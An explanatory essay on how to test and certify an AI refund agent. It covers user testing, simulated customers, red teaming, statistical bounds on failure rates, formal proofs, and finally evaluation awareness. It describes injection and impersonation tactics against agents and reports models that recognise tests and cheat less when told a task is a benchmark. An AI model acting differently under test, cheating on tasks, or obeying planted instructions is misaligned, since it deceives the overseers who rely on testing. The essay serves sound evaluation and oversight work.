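The WCAG 3.0 draft includes user testing through "assertions", documented statements that an organisation follows a particular practice. For example, an organisation can assert that it tested its captions with people who need them and dealt with the problems it found. Other assertions concern tests of menus, help pages and unnecessary steps. One is close to the refund agent's duty not to mislead. In it, the organisation states that people with cognitive or mental-health disabilities took part in a test for misleading wording, pressure and misdirection, and that it removed any deceptive practices found.

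Readers would learn little about these tests. For captions, an organisation must publish who is making the assertion and when the testing was done. W3C recommends recording the number of participants, their disabilities and the problems found, but only in internal documents. A company that tested its captions with two people could therefore publish the same assertion as one that tested them with fifty.

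Conformance currently depends only on the core requirements, and the working group hasn't decided whether assertions can ever affect it. Assertions would count towards Bronze, Silver and Gold awards above conformance, though the group hasn't set the numbers required and is also considering a scoring system. The draft needs several more years of work.

Keeping assertions separate from conformance makes sense, for the same reason that showing a system was red-teamed doesn't prove it is safe. An AI certification scheme could also keep them separate, but it should require suppliers to publish the tasks, the number of participants and the failures.

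### Scenario tests with simulated customers

A scenario test gives a deployed AI system a realistic job and lets it use its tools. In τ-bench, a common test of this kind, an agent serves airline or retail customers by looking up and changing records in a database. A language model usually plays the customer, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Scenario tests can reveal faults that no list of questions would, such as promising a refund and then cancelling the wrong order. They are also cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

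*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

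The researchers scored how closely simulated customers resembled people on a 100-point scale that combined several measures. The best model scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, and the same shopping agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A supplier could therefore gain up to nine percentage points by choosing which model plays the customer, without improving the agent.

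With real people in the United States, the same agent had a 45% success rate on the 18 selected tasks. Its simulated rate on those tasks was 50%, because the researchers had chosen them evenly across simulated success rates from 0% to 100%. The averages are close, but the simulated rate was too low for some tasks and too high for others. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of people. Some of that gap may be chance, since five simulated runs are too few to show that a task is impossible. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded with only 39% of people, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

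Simulation would also have missed that the agent completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52% and 33%, though Seshadri and colleagues could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

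The database check also has limits. Zhou and colleagues found that its results had little to do with how people rated the service. An AI model can't reliably replace those ratings. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that sorts customers' cases and hands some to staff. Automated grading agreed with people on 76% to 92% of objective judgements, but on only about 60% of judgements about matters such as empathy and frustration.

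Simulated customers are therefore useful for finding faults before people are recruited for testing. A failure in simulation is worth investigating, but a high success rate is weak evidence of how the agent will do with the shop's real customers.

### How people do when they use a model

Medicine provides the clearest example of a model that did well alone but didn't help people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave each of them up to two everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care each scenario called for, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home.

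Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios included unnecessary details, so participants had to decide what to tell the model, as a real patient would.

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models talking with a person | 66% to 73% |
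| People after talking with a model | under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between people and models. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and people were not much better at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

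The control group had higher odds of identifying a relevant condition than people using models, by a factor of 1.76. People using models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3% on level of care.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would not have predicted this. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using the models gave the right answer. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship with people's scores. With only ten scenarios per model, Bean and colleagues couldn't rule out a moderate relationship, but a certifier would need a much stronger one to replace people with simulations.

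The researchers collected these data in autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may also be better at asking for missing information, as a doctor does when taking a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history alone led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 of 80 patients. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. The refund agent also needs to ask for missing information when a customer asks only whether they can still return a kettle.

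Trials with medically trained people have more encouraging results, though people assisted by a model often still do worse than the model alone. In a 2026 trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with a model's help and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The paper also describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which a model barely helped doctors, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than they did.

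The largest benefit was among 68 medical students. According to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, also a 2026 trial, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one. The students had enough training to recognise a good suggestion, which may explain much of the difference from the general public. The measured benefit also depends on what resources the comparison group has. In the kidney trial, clinicians without the model had no other resources to use instead, while most of Bean and colleagues' control group searched the internet or used trusted websites such as the NHS's.

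The same model might help one group of people and not another, and we can't tell which group it helps from its score alone. A certificate for a medical chatbot would need evidence from people like those who will use the chatbot, comparing it with whatever they would use otherwise.

### Adversarial testing by experts

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a specialist tests the agent with tactics that ordinary participants rarely try but a fraudster will use. The specialist might spread a refund claim over several conversations, pretend to be a manager, or put an instruction in a delivery note that the agent will read.

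Experts can also recognise failures that users would miss. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors led an evaluation of 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients might ask. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of each chatbot's answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. Because doctors judged the answers, the evaluation didn't measure what patients would have understood or done.

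One successful attack proves that the agent can fail, but it doesn't show how often customers will run into that failure, because attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose. As with AIUC-1's simulations, a lack of successful attacks means little unless the reader knows what the testers tried. The test report should also state who the testers were, how long they worked and what access they had, since they may have had only two days and little experience of refund fraud.

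Skilled testers are expensive, and a supplier can waste their work by blocking only the exact wording that succeeded. After a fix, someone else should try to get the same result another way.

### Objections to testing with people

The most common objection to user testing is that its samples are small, which makes them unsuitable for estimating failure rates, but they can still reveal real problems. Five people will probably reveal a problem that affects one customer in three, but will probably miss one that affects one in fifty. If the first three people in a test can't work out how to start a return, the supplier can fix that without recruiting more.

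Testing with people can be fairly inexpensive, at least when they can do it online. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. That excludes the time of seven doctors, three pilot studies and the researchers' own work, so most of the expense may well be in preparing good scenarios. Tests with disabled people can cost much more per person, because the tester may have to find people who use particular equipment and watch them individually. It makes sense to run tools like A11yNavigator first to catch simple faults, such as a button that doesn't work, so that participants can use their sessions to find other problems.

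Some people also doubt that user tests are repeatable, since a different group might give a different result. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having three separate groups do the same 165 tasks. The groups were much more like one another than any simulated customer was like them. They all came from one recruitment platform, which probably made them more alike than three groups of real customers would be. But the results of automated tests also depend on which simulated customer is used, as the nine-point difference between simulated customers shows.

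The objection about pass marks is harder to answer because no standard limits how many customers may misunderstand their rights. A supplier who sees the results first can choose a pass mark it has already met, so the scheme owner should set the mark before testing. A less arbitrary pass mark would require people who use the agent to do at least as well as a control group who use the shop's written returns page. This comparison would show whether the agent had made customers worse off, but it wouldn't prove that the agent is good, because the page might be terrible.

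People playing a role still have nothing at stake, which weakens the test. A customer who has really lost £60 on a kettle may argue for longer than someone paid to play the part. Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards more realistic conditions once a system succeeds with scenarios. A shop could do this by interviewing customers after real conversations.

### A test plan for the refund agent

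The supplier should provide a copy of the live agent with the same model, instructions and tools, connected to a test version of the payment system. The plan covers the two draft requirements and adds checks that customers can operate the chat window and understand what the agent tells them.

| Requirement | Method | People | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use the chat window | Automated screen reader test, then observed tasks | 10 disabled customers, at least 4 of them screen reader users | Nobody meets a barrier |
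| Refunds and store credit on an order never exceed £200 | Scripted scenarios, then adversarial testing | 4 specialists for 5 days each | No breaches |
| The agent tells customers with faulty goods about their legal remedy | Simulated customers to find faults, then conversations with people | 200 people in 5 groups of 40 | No denials, and omissions in at most 1% of conversations |
| Customers understand the remedy | Questions after each conversation | The same 200, and 200 others who use the returns page | The agent's users do at least as well |

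To test the refund limit, two of the specialists should know refund fraud and two should know how to manipulate AI models. They should have the agent's instructions, so that they don't spend the first three days guessing them. The payment records will show any breach, and the testers should list blocked requests separately.

The five groups could be people over 65, people writing in a second language, people with dyslexia or a learning disability, speakers of a regional or minority dialect, and other customers. Each person would do four tasks. Two would involve faulty goods, including the kettle, and one would involve a late delivery. In the fourth, the customer has changed their mind after the return period and has no legal remedy. This task would catch an agent that promises everyone a refund.

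The kettle scenario should include the purchase date, the fault and a few irrelevant details, such as the colour and a discount code. It shouldn't mention the law or suggest any wording, because the test partly checks whether the agent asks about a fault the customer hasn't mentioned. After the conversation, the tester would ask the participant, "What, if anything, can you ask the shop to do?" and compare the reply with a consumer lawyer's answer key. The control group would answer the same question after reading the returns page.

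This gives 400 conversations about faulty goods for two assessors to read separately. If all 400 conversations include the remedy, they are just about enough to support the 1% limit, but the 80 in each group are too few to support that limit for the group. The scheme should still publish the results by group, because the average could easily hide a difference as large as the one between dialects in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

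If the scheme pays participants £8 each and specialists £800 a day, the 400 people will cost £3,200 and the adversarial testing £16,000. A supplier with a smaller budget could shorten the adversarial testing, because the payment software already enforces the refund limit. Replacing the 200 people with simulated customers to save money would be a mistake, because no software can enforce the requirement on legal rights.

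The simulated conversations should come first, while faults are still easy to fix. If the agent later fails in tests with people and the supplier changes it, the scheme should recruit new participants and write new scenarios. A pass on the old scenarios might show only that the agent now handles those particular cases, such as the one about kettles.

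## How many tests a claim needs, and what can be proved instead

A supplier can often run thousands of simulated conversations for less than it costs to recruit a few hundred people. Suppose the refund agent's supplier runs 5,000 and reports no failures. A shop that expects a million conversations needs to know how many of them could still fail.

### The bound for a clean test

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of conversations, and whether it fails in one has no bearing on the others. It gets through one conversation with probability 1 − p, and through n conversations with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

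(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

So the supplier's 5,000 clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of about 600 in a million. To show that the agent fails less than once in a million conversations, the supplier would need about three million clean ones.

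The agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the limit, since the test gives only the worst rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. The limit also depends on the confidence level. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same 5,000 runs give a limit of about 0.014%. A buyer should check which level a supplier used.

The chance that the true rate is below a 95% limit is not necessarily 95%, because it depends on the observer's opinion of the agent before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do the calculation for an observer who starts with no opinion. For this observer, software that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length. For the refund agent, that means an even chance of a failure in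 the next 5,000 conversations, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through the next million without one. An observer with good reasons to trust the agent would be more optimistic, but would need evidence for those reasons.

Even one failure makes a noticeable difference. These are the numbers of conversations that a scheme needs to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence:

| Failures found | Conversations needed |
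|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The test plan for customers' rights had 400 conversations about faulty goods. If the agent omits the legal remedy in one of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.2%, so it hasn't met the 1% limit. If it omits the remedy in four, the observed rate is exactly 1%, but the true rate could be 2.3%. A scheme should therefore apply its pass mark to the upper limit, not to the observed rate.

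### When 5,000 runs are worth fewer

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the supplier's 5,000 conversations are 50 scenarios with 100 variants each, and the variants differ only in the customer's name and order number. An agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other 99 correctly. The effective sample may then be close to 50, which would put the limit near 6%, about a hundred times the supplier's figure.

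Most tests fall in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of runs, m is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same scenario. Even a low correlation of 0.1 reduces 5,000 runs to an effective sample of about 460, which gives a limit of 0.65%. The supplier can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because nothing failed, so it has to justify its assumption another way. The test with people has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each participant has two conversations about faulty goods. If both tend to go the same way, the 400 conversations could be worth as few as 200 independent ones, which would give a limit of 1.5%.

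Rewording the customer's message produces more useful variants than changing the order number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but the riskiest of the 25 rewordings raised this to 19%. The researchers studied fairly small models and harmful requests, so ordinary questions about refunds may vary less. Still, a supplier that tests one wording per scenario could easily miss another that often fails.

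The bound also applies only to the mix of situations tested. Suppose the agent omits the legal remedy in one of every 200 conversations about faulty goods and never fails otherwise. If only 1% of the test conversations concern faulty goods, the supplier has a 78% chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 runs. But if faulty goods make up 20% of the shop's real conversations, the agent will fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations, well above the bound of 600. To avoid this mismatch, the supplier could report a separate bound for each situation. With only 50 test conversations about faulty goods, the bound for those would be about 6%.

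Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software in general. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A certificate based on one shop's customers is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave with another shop's customers.

A low average failure rate offers little protection against an adversary. If one message in 100,000 produces an improper refund, a test of 5,000 random messages has a 95% chance of missing it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day. The fraudster can also keep resending a message that usually fails. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of them, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful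 answer. So a clean result in the simulations behind an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't establish a failure rate against fraudsters, however many simulations were run.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). In Im's study of customer-service agents, an AI grader missed at least ten of eleven forbidden changes to the database. If a grader catches one failure in eleven, 5,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.66% rather than 0.06%. This matters less for the refund limit, which can be checked without an AI grader.

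The count starts again when the supplier changes the agent. If the supplier finds a failure after 3,000 runs, rewrites the instructions and then completes 2,000 clean runs, only the last 2,000 count, because the new instructions may have introduced a fault. The limit is then 0.15%. All these calculations also assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which isn't certain.

### Failure rates too low to test

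Self-driving cars show how quickly the required testing grows. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles instead of conversations. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

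That is the best case. If the cars were as safe as human drivers and the company wanted to estimate their death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Less severe harms are easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars did no worse.

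Aviation has much stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

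Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults tend to appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

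Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can establish the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and in 16 days for one that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because systems that seldom receive an input usually take longer to process each one.

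The refund agent is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, because the supplier can run many copies of it at once. Three million simulated conversations may be affordable, but people would need 100,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. An AI grader is faster, but then the claim depends on which failures the grader misses and on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also observed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible in software testing generally, so the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output was correct.

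Littlewood and Strigini defend attaching probabilities to design faults, because people deciding which engineering practices give the best assurance still have to argue about which ones make accidents less likely. They respect but reject the view of some engineers that nobody should use such numbers because they encourage self-delusion. An honest statement of low confidence is useful. The numerical limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for tests, so they never proposed a single limit for all software, though some readers assumed they had.

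They do object to an aviation standard of the time. In their summary, which some people called a caricature, the standard required a very low probability of failure, stated that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted some other, insufficient method instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, which recommends statistical testing but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. An AI certification scheme could easily end up in the same position by requiring that an agent "never" misleads anyone and then accepting 500 clean conversations. It would be more honest to state the limit on the failure rate that 500 clean conversations support, about 0.6%, and let the buyer decide whether that is acceptable.

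The supplier's record with earlier products adds only limited evidence. Suppose its last ten agents all met their targets, and nobody has any other reason to trust its methods. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 10, gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next agent will meet its target too. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high where a failure could kill someone. The formula also assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the observation that costly analyses in support of very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong.

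### Forecasting rare failures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures nobody saw during development can become common once enough people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests.

An ordinary test records whether one reply to a query was bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad reply. A query that produces three bad replies in 100 attempts is more worrying than one that produces none, even if both got a good reply the first time. They ranked the queries by this probability, p, and converted the p of each of the ten riskiest to a score, −log(−log p). Near the top of the ranking, these scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. By extending the line, the researchers could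 forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

They tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling thousands of replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts were less accurate across all their settings, with an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

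In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word essential to the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would produce that word in more than half of its replies. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though a model's answers may differ from what it would do.

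These results are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but an error of a factor of ten is large when the forecast decides whether a system passes. If the forecast is one failure in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could be one in 10,000. The researchers never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. They didn't study what happens when customers start asking different questions, or when attackers learn from their failures.

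To apply the method to the refund agent, the supplier might write 1,000 different messages about faulty goods and run each one 200 times. If a few messages produced omissions in 2% or 5% of runs, the supplier could forecast the omission rate of the worst message among 100,000. If none of the 200,000 runs produced an omission, the supplier would have no failure rates to extrapolate from and could only use the zero-failure bound for the individual messages.

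Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate very low probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

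Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to predict the worst risk among new queries. From 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, they reliably predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But all the rewordings came from the same AI model, so this was easier than predicting the worst risk among messages from real customers. The method also requires access to the tested model's weights, and an AI model still has to judge which replies are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single replies, whereas the refund agent holds conversations and uses tools. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such direct estimates of individual rare events from forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which are better suited to predicting when failures will start to appear as use grows. A certification scheme could use both, but it would still need test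 messages that resemble real ones.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof does not rely on sampling. It starts with a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and a mathematical model of the program and the computer it runs on. The proof shows that the program in the model meets the specification for every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test.

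A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step of a proof, so the proof can be written by an unreliable author, even an AI model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker itself is small enough for people to verify very carefully. Kleppmann expects this approach to make proofs much cheaper.

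In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such proofs had previously taken experts years. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. They turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no permitted input could cause a crash.

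According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library, where certain inputs could make the program write past the memory set aside for them. Fuzz testing can miss such a bug for years because it may never try those inputs, whereas a proof can't be completed until the bug is fixed.

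The guarantee covers 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. They also don't show that the results are correct, so a library for reading dates could satisfy such a proof and still confuse 3 April with 4 March. A proof can cover correct results if the specification includes them. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published definition.

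The scope of a proof, like that of a certificate, is therefore an essential part of the claim. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. In other kinds of engineering, designers can allow for an imperfect model by making a part stronger than the model requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because its failures usually come from unusual combinations of events rather than excessive load. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Such data would help a certifier decide how much confidence to place in a proof.

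### Proving the refund limit

The refund limit is suitable for a proof because the payment software can enforce it. The software keeps a running total for each order and rejects any request that would take the total above £200.

The proof takes three steps. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. A refused request leaves the total unchanged. An accepted request leaves it at £200 or less, because the software would otherwise have refused it. So no series of requests, however long, can take the total above £200.

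This argument makes no assumption about the AI model. The limit holds even if a fraudster persuades the agent to request £5,000 or the shop switches to a worse model next year. A test of 5,000 conversations would establish much less, and only for the version tested.

The argument does make assumptions about the payment software, and an assessor should check them:

- Every refund goes through this software. The agent must not have another route, such as a tool for issuing vouchers.
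- The software handles requests one at a time. If two requests for £150 arrive at the same moment, it might check both against a total of zero and pay £300.
- The amounts are positive. If the software accepted a refund of minus £100, it might lower the recorded total without getting any money back.

Ordinary tests could easily miss the second fault, because the two requests might have to arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. A formal proof would reveal it only if the model of the software included simultaneous requests. Anthropic's proofs wouldn't have revealed it, because they deal with programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time. For a shop's refund limit, a careful review of the code and a few targeted tests may be enough, but a bank might well want a full proof.

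Even a perfect proof does not fix gaps in the requirement, such as allowing a fraudster to spread refunds over many orders. The shop could add a limit per customer or per day and prove that the system enforces it. But whether a particular refund is deserved depends on facts outside the payment system, such as whether the parcel arrived.

There is no comparable proof that the agent never misleads a customer, because nobody can define "misleads" precisely enough for a specification. The shop could prove something narrower. Suppose that when a customer selects "my item is faulty", the software adds a lawyer-written paragraph about their legal remedy to the agent's first reply. A programmer can prove that the software always does this.

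This would be an improvement because the shop would no longer depend on the model to mention the remedy. But the kettle's owner may not select the option. The agent might also write, just below the lawyer's paragraph, that the return period is over. The shop would still have to test whether customers understood their rights, and the certificate should state separately what the supplier proved and what it only tested.

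### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending proof from small pieces of software to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability of harm.

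Their main argument is that tests alone can't give the level of assurance that people demand of aircraft or nuclear power stations, and the sample sizes above support this. A test with no failures also becomes less convincing as the possible harm grows, because the acceptable failure rate falls and the required number of runs rises.

Critics mostly doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the serious threats from AI arise in a physical world that nobody can model or measure accurately enough. This is close to Littlewood and Strigini's older objection, but the problem is much harder here because a hospital or a city doesn't follow a published design, as a computer's processor does.

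The October 2026 proofs weaken the objection that formal proof is too laborious for most real software, but they don't weaken Dickson's objection. If AI can write millions of lines of proof with little effort, most of the remaining work is in the specification and the world model, and a proof checker can't detect mistakes in either.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not be accurate if it is cautious. The refund proof, for example, holds whatever the agent requests, so nobody has to predict those requests. The same approach could work for a robot with a software speed limit, or for a chemical plant with an independent shutdown system.

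A cautious world model doesn't help with claims about customers' rights, because a model that allowed for any possible misunderstanding would classify even a perfectly clear reply as unsafe. To prove anything useful, the modeller would have to decide which misunderstandings are realistic, and could find that out only by asking customers what they understood.

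## Why a system that passed may behave differently in use

A failure rate estimated from tests is valid in use only if the agent behaves the same way with customers. This condition fails if the model recognises the test, if the developer tuned it to the test, if the shop runs a different configuration, or if something changes after the assessor issues the certificate. A pass doesn't rule out any of these, and each needs its own check.

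### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

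Repeating the laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The EU has since added a road test to its approval procedure for new cars.

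Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to distinguish tests from real use, but an AI model can come to do so without anyone intending it, probably in part because many test scenarios look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and developers report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 appeared, from its internal activity, largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

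Later models have higher rates of test awareness. Anthropic examined test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. The figures for the two companies' models come from different tests and definitions, so they don't show which model is more aware.

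Neither figure measures how often a model misbehaves, since a model could notice a test and act exactly as it would have anyway. cheema complains in the post that Anthropic's system card gives little idea of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats this as a general problem. It found that some models can tell tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly (summarised in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report concludes that reliable safety testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*).

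A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Two Claude models did a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, an extra line at the start told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
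| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 cheated at the first column's rate at work and at the second column's rate in tests it recognised, those tests would understate its cheating about fivefold. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The extra line may also have acted as a reminder to behave well, which is different from the model detecting a test unprompted.

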